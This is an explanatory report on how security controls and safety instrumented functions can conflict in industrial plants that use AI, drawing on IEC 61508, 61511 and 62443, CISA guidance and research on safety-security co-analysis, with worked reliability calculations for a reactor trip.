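# Conflicts between security controls and safety functions in AI-enabled industrial systems

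## Industrial control, safety functions and the places where AI is used

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water plants use computers to run physical processes that can injure people or poison their surroundings if they go wrong. Safety functions guard against such accidents by automatically bringing a process to a safe state, often a shutdown, when a dangerous condition arises. Plants also need security controls to prevent, detect or limit unauthorised access or change. The two usually help each other, since an intruder who can reprogram a shutdown system can also disable it. But they can conflict, because a software patch, a locked account or an automatic response to a security alarm can stop a plant from running or from shutting down safely.

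Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, as distinct from office IT. For a long time OT needed few security controls, because outsiders could hardly reach it. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how OT moved from proprietary protocols on specialised, isolated hardware to standard computers and operating systems connected to business networks and remote maintenance staff. Machine-learning models add a further difficulty, because an attacker can sometimes change what a model does without breaking into any controller, by altering the data it learns from or reads.

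### Normal control

The basic process control system (BPCS) runs a plant in normal operation through many control loops. In each loop, a sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and works out a command for an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, to carry out. The loop repeats within milliseconds in fast machinery and within minutes in slow processes. In some linked loops, one controller's output becomes the next one's set point. Operators monitor the loops on screens, where they can also change the set points.

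In a reactor where two chemicals combine and give off heat, the reaction speeds up as the mixture gets hotter, so heat that the plant fails to remove produces more heat. Normally, a thermometer measures the temperature, and a controller compares it with a set point of, say, 120 °C and opens or closes a valve on the cooling water. If the thermometer sticks at 118 °C, the controller keeps sending too little water, the operator's screen shows nothing wrong, and the real temperature climbs. If nothing stops it, the reaction runs away and the pressure can burst the vessel.

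For this reason the reactor has a high-temperature trip. When the temperature passes 150 °C, the trip closes the feed valve to stop more chemicals from entering and opens a vent into a larger space to lower the pressure. The chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* includes a version of this example.

### Why the safety system stands apart

The trip is useless if it reads the same stuck thermometer, so it needs its own. For the same reason, it needs its own logic and its own way of moving the valves. A safety instrumented system (SIS) carries out safety functions like this one using sensors, logic, and valves or switches that are separate from normal control. It must work when needed, even after years of doing nothing visible.

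The trip is also one of several protection layers, which are independent safeguards against the same accident. A high-temperature alarm at 135 °C might give the operator time to act before the trip activates. A mechanical relief valve might open if the trip fails. Each layer adds protection only to the extent that whatever disables one leaves the others working.

A spurious trip, a shutdown when no dangerous condition exists, loses production, and restarting a chemical process is also hazardous. Designers therefore often fit three thermometers and let the SIS act when any two read too high, so that one faulty thermometer can neither shut the plant down nor prevent a real trip. They also often choose valves that a spring pushes to the safe position when power or compressed air fails, so that an SIS without power leaves the reactor shut down rather than unprotected.

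The degree of separation between the SIS and the BPCS varies from plant to plant. According to Stouffer and colleagues, engineers historically kept the SIS physically and logically separate from the rest of the control system, with no network connection between them. Some modern designs, which they call integrated control and safety systems, allow the SIS and the BPCS to communicate. This lets operators see the state of the safety system on their ordinary screens, but it also creates a path between two systems that previously had none.

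### How reliable a trip must be

Engineers express the reliability of a safety function as its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when it is needed. For the reactor, a demand is a temperature above 150 °C. The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs defines PFD as a kind of non-availability. A PFD of 0.005 means that the trip is out of action, without anyone knowing, for 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year.

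A trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends on testing as much as on hardware. If the trip develops a hidden, dangerous fault once in 100 years on average and staff test it every year, a fault can occur at any point between tests, so it stays hidden for half a year on average. The trip is therefore unable to work for about half a year in every 100, which gives a PFD of about 0.005. The general formula is PFD ≈ λT/2, where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T is the time between tests. Testing every two years instead would double the PFD to about 0.01.

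A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how reliably a safety function must work, on a scale from 1 to 4. For functions that act only on demand, each grade corresponds to a band of average PFD ten times lower than the one before. The first three columns below follow the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of slides from an industry group. The last column applies the bands to a reactor that overheats once in 10 years.

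| SIL | Average PFD | Risk reduction | Average time between accidents at one demand in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 times | over 100, up to 1,000 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 times | over 1,000, up to 10,000 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 times | over 10,000, up to 100,000 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 times | over 100,000, up to 1,000,000 years |

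With a PFD of 0.005 the reactor's trip falls in SIL 2, and the stretched test interval would drop it to SIL 1. The accident frequency is the demand frequency times the PFD:

0.1 demands a year × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year, or one accident in 2,000 years.

Engineers usually start with the accident rate the owner will tolerate and work out how reliable the trip must be. If the owner will tolerate at most one runaway in 1,000 years and expects one demand in 10 years, the trip may fail on no more than one demand in 100. A failure probability of 0.005 is half that limit. Even at the resulting rate of one runaway in 2,000 years, a single reactor that runs for 30 years has about a 1.5% chance of an accident, and a company with 100 such reactors should expect one every 20 years.

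This calculation holds only if failures are independent and accidental. They are independent if whatever causes the overheating does not affect whether the trip works. Suppose instead that one demand in 100 comes from a fault that also disables the trip, such as the loss of a shared power supply that the designers failed to allow for. The effective PFD then rises from 0.005 to about 0.015, which triples the risk to about one accident every 670 years.

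The calculation assumes that failures are accidental, which does not hold when there is an attacker. The chapter on the two IEC standards distinguishes three things an intruder could do to such a plant: create the hazard, make it more frequent, or inhibit the safety function. The calculation accounts for none of them. If an intruder pushes the temperature past the limit every day, any hidden fault in the trip leads to a runaway within a day, so runaways happen about as often as hidden faults, once in 100 years. That is twenty times as often as planned, not counting the wear that daily overheating causes to the vessel. If the intruder disables the trip, the PFD is 1 and the next overheating causes the accident. An intruder who can do both can choose when the accident happens, and records of past failures cannot give a probability for that.

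### The three standards

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. The second edition, published in 2010, has seven parts. Most of the requirements are in the first three, which cover general requirements, systems and hardware, and software. SIL and PFD come from this standard. The PFD covers random hardware failures. Design mistakes and software bugs are not random, so the standard deals with them through development methods that become stricter as the SIL rises. Security policies and services are outside its scope, but the analyst must consider malevolent or unauthorised action when listing hazards. If an attack is reasonably foreseeable, the standard recommends a security threats analysis but does not require one.

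IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries such as refining, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. It covers the SIS from the first hazard study through design, installation, operation and modification to decommissioning. It is used mainly by companies that own and run plants, while makers of safety equipment work to IEC 61508. The 2016 edition is firmer on security. It requires plants to assess the security risks to the SIS and the devices connected to it, design the SIS to withstand those risks, and protect access to the interface through which engineers change its program. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* (2017) argues that these requirements still fall short. It lists weaknesses that investigators found at nuclear power plants, such as default passwords and undocumented internet connections, and concludes that the clauses in the two standards would eliminate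 none of them.

IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial automation and control systems, published jointly by the IEC and the International Society of Automation. Separate groups of documents cover the security programmes of plant owners and service providers, the design of whole systems, and the development and features of individual components. The central idea in system design is the zone, a group of assets that share security requirements. Zones are linked by conduits, and the plant controls what passes through them. The reactor site might have one zone for the SIS, another for the BPCS and a third for the office network, with a single monitored conduit between each pair that has to communicate. The series also requires that security measures not harm essential functions, which are those needed for health, safety, the environment or the availability of the equipment.

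Each zone receives a target security level from 1 to 4, according to the kind of attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources and generic skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 covers similar attackers with extensive resources and high motivation. Despite the similar numbering, a security level can't be used in the reactor calculation as a SIL can, because it describes an attacker rather than a range of probabilities that an engineer can multiply by a demand rate.

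### Where AI sits in a plant

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) includes a table of what AI does at each level of a plant. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The table follows the Purdue Model, a common scheme that groups a plant's equipment into levels, from the valves at the bottom to the office at the top. The examples below, one for each level, come from the reactor site.

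| Level | Equipment | At the reactor | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Thermometers, feed valve, vent | Readings to train models or reveal significant deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Temperature controller | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | Local supervision | Operator's screen | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
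| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Store of past readings | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office computers | Language models and AI agents for workflows; analysis of plant and office data, including threat detection |

At level 1, anomaly detection might mean a small model that has learned how the reactor's temperature normally responds to the cooling valve and raises an alert when the valve is wide open but the temperature keeps rising. Predictive maintenance, at level 3, works over weeks or months. A model compares the cooling pump's vibration with the histories of pumps that failed and estimates when this one will need repair. The agencies give a hypothetical example in which a model should predict a generator's failures 30 days ahead. The only risk they list is that staff replace parts too early, but the risk that would matter at the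 reactor is a failure the model misses.

Operator advice goes further, with the model recommending an action and a person deciding whether to take it. Language models mostly run on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant, and the agencies say these models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. This closes the network path back to the plant, but advice can still return through the person who reads it.

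A model's level in the control hierarchy determines how much time people have to catch its mistakes. A maintenance forecast has no effect until a planner acts on it, whereas a model inside a controller can act within one cycle of the control loop.

The table is limited as evidence because the agencies describe its entries as "established and potential" uses without separating the two. It also has no row for the SIS. The nearest entry is the level 1 model that helps to keep a known safe state, which sounds much like a safety function. The agencies define AI so broadly that it includes ladder logic, the simple rule-based programming of ordinary controllers, and even some safety instrumented systems. By that definition, plants have used AI for decades. The agencies' advice concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents, which are the systems at issue here.

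A plant may acquire AI without choosing to add it. CISA and its partners report that vendors increasingly build AI into the devices they sell, and that some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. They urge buyers to demand that vendors disclose what the product contains and provide a way to switch the AI features off.

### How many plants use it

Surveys differ widely on how much industry uses AI, largely because they count different things. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) draws on a survey of over 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries and covers firms with annual revenue above $100 million. On AI in industrial operations, 20% reported mature deployment at scale, 41% broad deployment across several sites, 25% early deployment in selected areas, and 14% exploration or pilots. These shares add up to 100%, so every firm counted was at least exploring AI.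 The figures therefore describe progress among large firms already interested in AI. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the networks that such projects run on.

Parsec, which sells software to manufacturers, surveyed 1,200 manufacturing leaders for a 2026 report and found that 72% had adopted AI in some form, but only 10% at scale. Cisco's figure for broad or mature deployment was 61%, and the gap is too wide to treat either figure as representative of industry as a whole. OECD researchers, who interviewed European companies and business associations between December 2024 and April 2025, called adoption in manufacturing "modest and highly fragmented".

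Official statistics cover firms of all kinds and count AI used anywhere in the business. Eurostat data in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* show that 20.0% of EU companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The share among electricity and utility companies was 34%, which would include a utility that uses a chatbot only to write customer letters. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of US firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026. Some of that rise may come from a change the Census Bureau made to its survey question in November 2025, from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function.

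Security teams are also adopting AI, which makes the model a security control. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a survey sponsored by two security vendors, 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, and 7.9% had deployed it for more than one function.

Trials are clearly common, at least among large firms. For the reactor, the important difference is between a model that forecasts pump repairs and one that can move a valve, but none of these figures separates the two.

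## What counts as a conflict between safety and security

Researchers use four relations to describe how safety and security requirements affect each other: one may depend on the other, they may reinforce each other, they may oppose each other, or they may be independent. They usually cite *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (2015) by Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues for this scheme, but it is older. Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, trace it to *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP* (2010) by Pietre-Cambacedes and Bouissou. Kriaa's thesis, *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems* (2016), traces it further back, to papers by Eames and Moffett and by Novak, and illustrates each relation.

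In a conditional dependency, one property holds only if the other does. The reactor's high-temperature trip protects the vessel only if nobody has altered its program, so the reactor's safety depends on the trip's security. Security can also depend on safety. In Kriaa's example, safety alarms take priority on the operators' screens during an accident and crowd out the security alarms, so an intruder goes unnoticed.

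Mutual reinforcement means that a measure taken for one purpose also serves the other. A digital thermometer sends a short checksum with each temperature reading so that the trip's logic can detect corruption from electrical noise. A message authentication code, which only a device with the secret key can compute, reveals both accidental corruption and deliberate changes. Kriaa, following Novak, notes that the code can replace the checksum.

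Antagonism counts as a conflict. The classic example is an exit door in a building with restricted access, which should be unlocked in a fire but locked against intruders. At the reactor, the trip's manufacturer may need a remote connection to diagnose a fault quickly, but that connection could also let attackers in. Kriaa describes this problem on offshore oil and gas installations, where outside vendors increasingly need remote access to the SIS.

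Safety and security are independent when neither affects the other. For example, encrypting the reactor's recipes on the office network protects a trade secret without affecting the trip. Kriaa considers such cases worth identifying because engineers may otherwise assume that a safety review has already dealt with a security risk.

These definitions are loose. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, compared 14 modelling methods and found that none had introduced new ways to represent the four relations. They propose a stricter definition, under which two undesirable events are antagonistic if some third event always causes at least one of them. Taken literally, it excludes their own example of the door, which can stay locked for years without a fire or a burglar. Their probabilistic version works better. Let A be a choice, such as locking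 the door, B a safety failure and C a security failure. The choice creates a conflict if

P(B | A) > P(B | not A) and P(C | not A) > P(C | A).

Locking the door makes death in a fire more likely and burglary less likely. Conflicts under this definition vary in size, and some are too small to matter.

### Harm from the attack and harm from the defence

In the strict sense, safety and security conflict when a security measure works as intended but makes the plant less safe, or when a safety measure opens a way in for attackers. For example, security staff might cut off a controller that is behaving suspiciously, leaving the operators unable to see the reactor's temperature. An attack that causes harm is not a conflict in this sense. If an intruder disables the reactor's trip and the vessel bursts, safety and security engineers would both have wanted to keep the intruder out.

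Much of the literature concentrates on harm from attacks. In *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2026) make this criticism of work on zero trust, an approach that checks every access request, wherever on the network it comes from. They calculate the cyber risk that remains after a restriction separately from the physical harm the restriction causes. In their simulation of an electricity grid under attack, taking away a device's authority to send commands could itself cause physical harm. They do not claim that their method makes systems safe in general.

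Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, studied the opposite case, in which responses to faults help an attacker. Their test bench simulated the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used benchmark model of a chemical plant. When they modelled only attacks and equipment faults, a planning program found no route to the plant's critical failure. It found one after they added the prescribed responses to faults, because a diagnostic connection or a maintenance mode can expose machines that are normally out of reach. They assumed that the attacker already had access to the office network.

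Both kinds of harm occur in Li and Hankin's hypothetical pipeline. When pressure is abnormal, a central controller stops the pump and closes a valve. If the central controller cannot be reached, the pump's local controller stops the pump and signals the valve's controller to close the valve. Li and Hankin score the safety of each pipeline state as the number of safe conditions it meets minus the number of unsafe ones, and they score security the same way.

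| State of the pipeline | Safety score | Security score | Does the line shut down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, all links working | 2 | −3 | Yes |
| Attacker jams the link to the central controller | 1 | −3 | Yes, through the local controllers |
| Security patch then accidentally blocks the link between the local controllers | 0 | −2 | No |

Li and Hankin count a change as a conflict when one score rises and the other falls. Under that rule, the patch creates a conflict but the jamming does not, which matches the distinction between harm from the defence and harm from the attack. The scores weight every condition equally, so they show that a conflict exists but not how serious it is.

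### Conflicts through a system's life

In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis list 20 points on which safety and security are liable to conflict, grouped mostly by phase of a system's life. The table condenses their list.

| Phase | Subject | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Redundancy | Several different systems for one job remove single points of failure | An attacker can target all of them |
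| Requirements | Integrity levels | Standards set grades of rigour for each component | Regulations rarely set such grades |
| Requirements | Monitoring tools | Standards do not recommend AI for the most critical systems | Advanced monitoring relies on AI |
| Development | Programming tools | Change them as little as possible during a project | Tools that go unpatched for years give attackers an opening |
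| Design | Suppliers | Diverse components matter more than a simple supply chain | Each extra supplier adds weak points |
| Design | Encryption | Use it only where it justifies the added complexity | Use it for sensitive data as a matter of course |
| Design | Timing | The longest possible computing time must be known | Random delays and varying clock speeds help to hide secret keys |
| Design | Lists of permitted software | Each update needs an impact assessment | Updates must keep coming |
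| Operation | Maintenance | Revalidate after every patch | Patch continually |
| Operation | Response | Bring the whole system to a safe state gradually and stop harm at once | Quarantine or switch off a machine, or let an attack run to learn from it |
| Operation | Disclosure | Share lessons from accidents | Limit what attackers could learn |
| Operation | Detection | Accidents are usually obvious | Break-ins can stay hidden |
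| Risk assessment | System boundary | Fixed and known | May change with new equipment or malicious code |
| Risk assessment | Estimates | Past failures and numerical probabilities | Attackers' motives, which analysts seldom quantify |
| Risk assessment | Proportionality | UK law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable | No explicit requirement |

Menon and Vidalis present the entries as places to look for conflicts that a given system may or may not have. Several are differences of method that do no harm by themselves. For instance, accidents are easier to notice than break-ins, but this makes no safety requirement harder to meet. The entries on programming tools, timing and incident response meet the strict definition, because meeting a requirement for safety or security can defeat a requirement for the other. The last row is doubtful, since Menon and Vidalis note elsewhere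 in the paper that UK operators of essential services must take security measures that are "appropriate and proportionate".

The largest group, six of the 20 entries, concerns operation and maintenance, whereas research has concentrated on earlier phases. In *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems*, Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille (2020) classified 95 papers from 1992 to 2018 and found 33 on requirements, 28 on architecture and design, and three on testing. Implementation and deployment came up only in passing. Their search covered model-based engineering, which favours the early phases, so the imbalance may be smaller in the field as a whole.

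### Why the two fields disagree

Safety engineers usually calculate risk as likelihood times consequence and treat the two as independent. A thermometer is no more likely to stick at a reactor beside a town than at one in a desert. But attackers choose their targets, and Menon and Vidalis point out that a larger consequence can make an attack more attractive and therefore more likely. If a runaway reaction beside the town would do ten times as much harm, the risk from accidents is ten times higher there. If attackers are also ten times as likely to pick that site, the risk from attack is 100 times higher. Similarly, storing less of a dangerous chemical on site reduces the risk from attack by more than the risk from accidents, because it also makes the site a less attractive target.

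Past records are also more useful in safety than in security. Safety engineers can learn from them because a given type of valve fails at a fairly steady rate and their models assume that software always fails in the same way. The likelihood of an attack depends on who is attacking and what they know, and it can change overnight if someone publishes a vulnerability. Ian Verhappen, in Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* (2024), describes security analysts as treating the likelihood of an incident as one. This avoids estimating something nobody can measure, but it leaves analysts to rank threats by consequence alone. IEC 62443 takes an intermediate approach, defining security levels by how capable an attacker the plant must withstand.

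The third disagreement is about changing the system, and each group has good reason to see the other's normal practice as a hazard. A safety assessment describes a particular system with known components and connections, so any alteration may invalidate it. Security staff expect people to keep finding weaknesses, so a system that never changes becomes easier to attack over time.

Training adds to the problem. According to Kriaa, office IT puts confidentiality first and availability last, while industrial control reverses the order. Someone trained in office security sees refusing a doubtful connection as the cautious choice, but in a plant that connection may carry a reading the operator needs.

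### An attempt to detect and resolve conflicts

*Conflict Analysis and Resolution of Safety and Security Boundary Conditions* (Agbo and Mehrpouyan, 2022) proposes a method for finding and resolving conflicts and applies it to the Tennessee Eastman reactor. Safety experts first list the control actions, such as keeping the feed rates steady, and ask what happens if each one is missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. Security experts then list threats, such as altered commands or delayed readings. The two groups combine their results into joint requirements and look for situations where taking an action and not taking it both lead to harm. One example in the paper is a bank door that shuts when it detects a gun. In a fire, opening the door could let out an armed robber, but keeping it shut could trap people inside.

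The method then automatically turns each limit into statements that can be true or false. For reactant A, one of the reactor's ingredients, these are "the feed is at least 24%" and "the feed is at most 30%". A program called a satisfiability solver looks for a combination of true and false values that fits all the statements. When it finds a contradiction, it goes back to the choice that caused it, records a rule against repeating that choice and tries again. Experts use the sequence of choices to find the cause of the contradiction and revise the requirements.

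Agbo and Mehrpouyan ran the plant simulation for 50 hours, once undisturbed and once with each of three disturbances. Disturbance 1 is a sudden change in the ratio of two ingredients, disturbance 11 is random variation in the cooling water temperature, and disturbance 13 is a slow drift in the reaction speed.

| Quantity | Undisturbed | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 11 | Disturbance 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
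| Feed of reactant A (%) | 24 to 30 | 28 to 100 | 28 to 100 | 10 to 45 |
| Reactor pressure (kPa) | 2,800 to 3,000 | 2,760 to 2,820 | 2,780 to 2,960 | 2,500 to 2,900 |
| Stripper level (%) | 46 to 54 | 30 to 70 | −30 to 50 | 10 to 80 |
| Production cost index | 100 to 120 | 50 to 250 | 50 to 300 | 40 to 300 |

The paper reports that the disturbances led to a shutdown and concludes that disturbances 1, 11 and 13 should not be activated during production. This advice resolves little outside the simulation, because a plant manager cannot switch off variations in cooling water temperature as a simulator user can.

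The result also shows little about conflicts between safety and security, because no security requirement made a safety requirement harder to meet in these runs. The disturbances pushed the plant outside its limits, as an attack or an accident might. The solver adds little, because comparing the ranges in the table already shows which limits the plant broke. Its formula also links the ingredient ranges with "or", so a plant with only one ingredient in range would count as normal.

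During an attack, security requirements may call for shutting the plant down, while safety requirements may call for keeping it running as long as its readings stay within limits. Agbo and Mehrpouyan leave this conflict to future work, though it fits their test well: acting and not acting both cause harm.

### Three hard cases

Encryption takes computing time, which can make a safety function miss its deadline. Suppose the reactor's runaway becomes unstoppable 40 seconds after the temperature passes 150 °C, and the trip needs 12 seconds to read the temperature, process the reading and close the valve. Encrypting the reading might add a hundredth of a second, which makes no practical difference. But the same delay would make a machine guard too slow if it must stop a blade within 0.05 seconds and already needs 0.045. Whether encryption conflicts with safety therefore depends on the time to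 spare, which engineers can measure.

Designers add random delays so that attackers cannot work out a secret key from the time a calculation takes. These delays need an upper limit, because engineers cannot guarantee that the trip will act in time unless they can add the longest delay to their worst case.

Encryption can also stop the trip logic from reading the thermometer if the two devices' keys no longer match, so the designers must decide in advance whether that failure shuts the reactor down. Few plants need to keep temperatures secret, so for many plant signals a message authentication code is a better choice. Like encryption, it takes time to compute, but it protects the reading from tampering without hiding it.

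Redundancy is harder to classify. Kriaa cites some forms of it as examples of independence, because a second copy of a device helps against random failure but has the same security weaknesses. Menon and Vidalis treat diverse redundancy as a possible conflict, because components from several makers involve several supply chains.

Both views can be right about the reactor's three thermometers, of which two must read high to trigger the trip. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising any one of them. If all three are the same model with the same flaw, the chance of blocking the trip remains 10%. If they come from different makers and their flaws are unrelated, the attacker needs two successes:

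3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or about 3%.

However, the chance that at least one of the three gives the attacker a foothold in the plant rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Diversity therefore protects the trip but makes the network easier to enter. Whether that is a conflict depends on what an attacker could reach from a compromised thermometer, which may be nothing if the devices are well separated.

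The most troublesome conflicts come from security controls that do no harm in normal operation. Kolb and colleagues mention passwords that protect patients' medical records but get in the way during an emergency. In Li and Hankin's pipeline, the patch removed a backup way to shut the line down. This lowered the safety score only because someone had jammed the link to the central controller, which could otherwise have shut the line down itself.

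A demand on the reactor's trip comes once in 10 years, so such a conflict could stay hidden that long, much like an undetected fault in the trip. The definition therefore has to cover every condition the plant must survive. Testing during normal operation isn't enough, and neither is testing the trip with all other systems working.

### Can better design remove the conflicts?

Some conflicts are design mistakes. Kriaa retells the story of a European luxury car whose doors unlocked when weight pressed on the roof, so that passengers could escape after the car rolled over. Thieves learned to unlock the car by jumping on the roof. A sensor that detected the roll itself would have avoided the conflict.

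Menon and Vidalis argue that defence in depth, meaning overlapping layers of protection, can deal with many of the rest. Engineers settle a conflict in favour of either safety or security, then add a layer to the other to make up for the loss. For example, the exit door can open freely from the inside but have an alarm, with a second, locked door between it and the control room. Both fields already work this way because neither expects to remove every hazard or threat.

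Agbo and Mehrpouyan warn that extra layers can introduce redundancy or new conflicts. They give no example and do not measure how often this happens, but the second locked door may itself block an escape route. Any added layer therefore needs the same checks as the measure it supports. Layers also cannot help when a single component must be in two states at once, such as a valve that must be open for one procedure and closed for another.

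Verhappen's objection is more practical. Safety and security specialists should work together from the first risk assessment, but they will not foresee every clash. Someone on a night shift may face one with no time to call for advice, so every organisation needs a default. Verhappen gives three options: put safety first and rely on security zones to contain the problem, put security first and let the safety system stop the plant if necessary, or hand control to the operator. Verhappen would choose safety first, but that option includes isolating devices to stop a problem from spreading. Lotto and colleagues point out that isolation can take away readings or controls that the operators need.

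## The rule that security must not impede essential functions

Verhappen argued that every organisation needs a default rule for conflicts nobody foresaw. In IEC 62443, the default is that essential functions come first and security controls must work around them. Part 3-3, *Industrial communication networks* (IEC, 2013), covers whole control systems. Its introduction justifies the rule on the grounds that companies bringing office security products into a plant may not fully understand their effects there. Under part 3-3, security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential services and functions.

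### What the rule requires

The definition of an essential function in part 4-2, which covers single components, includes equipment availability as well as health, safety and the environment. The series gives three main examples. At the reactor, these are the trip, the cooling-water controller, and the screen on which the operator watches and adjusts the process. The standard terms for their failures are loss of protection, loss of control and loss of view, respectively.

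Clause 4.2 of part 3-3 applies the rule to particular security controls. Checking someone's identity must not prevent a safety function from starting, and users must not be locked out of accounts used for essential functions. A flood of network traffic must not stop the safety function from acting. If a firewall closes and cuts a zone off from the rest of the plant, the essential functions inside the zone must keep working.

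The clause allows exceptions. Production and protection can both be essential functions, but protection ranks higher. A plant may accept a security measure that interrupts production if a risk assessment supports it, but not one that removes protection where people or the environment could be harmed.

### The emergency stop

*Terminology in IEC 62443*, an essay by a developer of safety-related products, uses the emergency stop as an easy case, since it must work without a panicking person having to type a password. Security staff have good reason to want a password, because it keeps strangers from stopping the plant and records who stopped it. But the reactor's runaway becomes unstoppable 40 seconds after the temperature passes 150 °C. If the trip fails and stopping the feed by hand takes 12 seconds, the operator has 28 seconds to notice and press the button. Someone who needs 10 seconds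 to type a password and gets it wrong twice will run out of time before finishing the third attempt.

Removing the password adds little risk, because the button can only move the reactor towards its safe state. Restarting the feed or bypassing the trip can still require a password, since nobody needs to do either in a hurry. This approach fails for equipment without a single safe state.

The plant can protect the button in other ways, such as a lock on the control room door or a camera. IEC 62443 calls these compensating countermeasures, which are measures that replace or supplement a component's built-in security capabilities. Suppose the control room's zone has a target security level of 2, but the operator's panel reaches only level 1 for identifying its users. The locked door compensates for the shortfall, so the plant can still use the panel there.

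The series is inconsistent about whether the panel's maker may then claim level 2. According to the essay, parts 2-2, 3-2 and 3-3 count only what a product can do unaided, while parts 4-2 and 6-2 also count requirements that the surrounding system meets for it. A buyer could therefore believe that a level 2 panel checks its users when the maker was relying on the buyer's door to control access. A March 2026 European draft amendment to part 4-2, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019), renames these substitutes "supporting measures". The component's documentation must describe them.

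### When the safety function itself is in doubt

The rule assumes that the safety function works and that security might interfere with it. It does not clearly cover cases where an attacker may already have altered the function.

Suppose monitoring software reports a change to the trip's program, and engineers put the chance that someone has disabled the trip at 10%. They could disconnect it for three days to check while the reactor keeps running, or leave it alone until the annual test a year away. With one demand in 10 years, the chances of an accident are roughly:

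- disconnecting the trip for three days: 0.1 × 3/365 ≈ 0.0008
- leaving it alone for a year: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Leaving the altered trip connected is about 12 times as dangerous as disconnecting it. But the rule, read literally, forbids disconnecting it, because that security measure would remove protection. Both figures behind this comparison assume that demands on the trip occur by chance, although an attacker who has altered it may be able to cause one.

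Stopping the reactor for the three days avoids both risks, and the clause permits it if a risk assessment justifies the lost production. Stopping is probably right for a reactor but is a worse choice for a waterworks, where it can harm people's health, so both stopping and continuing threaten an essential function of the highest rank. The rule does not specify how strong the evidence of tampering must be before the plant stops. If the threshold is low, an attacker who can fake such evidence could shut the plant down at will.

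### How many components have an essential function

People who work with the standard disagree about how common essential functions are. The essay describes colleagues who take the term to mean whatever customers buy the product for, in which case every product has one. It offers the "very uncertain" view that essential functions are rarer than many people believe and that many components have none.

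The difficulty lies in the word "availability". Every maker wants its product to be available, but a conveyor belt in a warehouse may not need high availability the way a power station does. A draft of part 1-1, the volume on terms and concepts, mentions high-value equipment, such as steam turbines, and products that especially need integrity, such as pharmaceuticals. According to the essay, the draft's new chapter on essential functions does little to clear up the question.

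The standard's own examples support the broader reading. If control and view always count as essential functions, nearly every controller and operator's screen performs one. The reactor's trip qualifies on either reading, so the dispute is mainly about equipment that endangers nobody when it stops.

The March 2026 draft would make the question less important for component makers, because any component meant for integration into a system would have to respect that system's essential functions. A network switch at the reactor would have to respect the trip, whether or not the switch has an essential function of its own. The draft, whose consultation closed in June 2026, aims to align part 4-2 with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. The draft's wording could therefore acquire legal weight.

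### Essential functions in the cloud

The breadth of the definition also affects which AI systems a plant can run in the cloud. A white paper from the International Society of Automation (ISA), co-publisher of IEC 62443, concludes that ideas such as zones and conduits still apply to industrial systems that use cloud services. It argues that the standard should cover cloud services that can change the physical state of the equipment, directly or indirectly. But essential functions that run in the cloud do not meet the standard.

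The limits in clause 4.2 also suggest that essential functions should not run in the cloud. Essential functions have to keep working when a firewall closes or the internet connection fails, and a function in the cloud stops in both cases.

A cloud connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If a trip's logic ran in the cloud, that connection alone would add 0.001 to the trip's probability of failure on demand, which already rules out SIL 3. Engineers could make the reactor shut down whenever the connection drops, but each drop would then cause a spurious trip.

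Suppose a cloud-hosted model recommends set points for the reactor's cooling water. Because its advice can indirectly change the temperature, the standard would cover the model under the white paper's argument. If the model only saves energy and the local controller can manage without it, it performs no essential function and can stay in the cloud. If it replaces the local controller, it probably fails the standard. On the broad reading of "essential", but not the narrow one, the same would apply to a model that controls a harmless conveyor belt.

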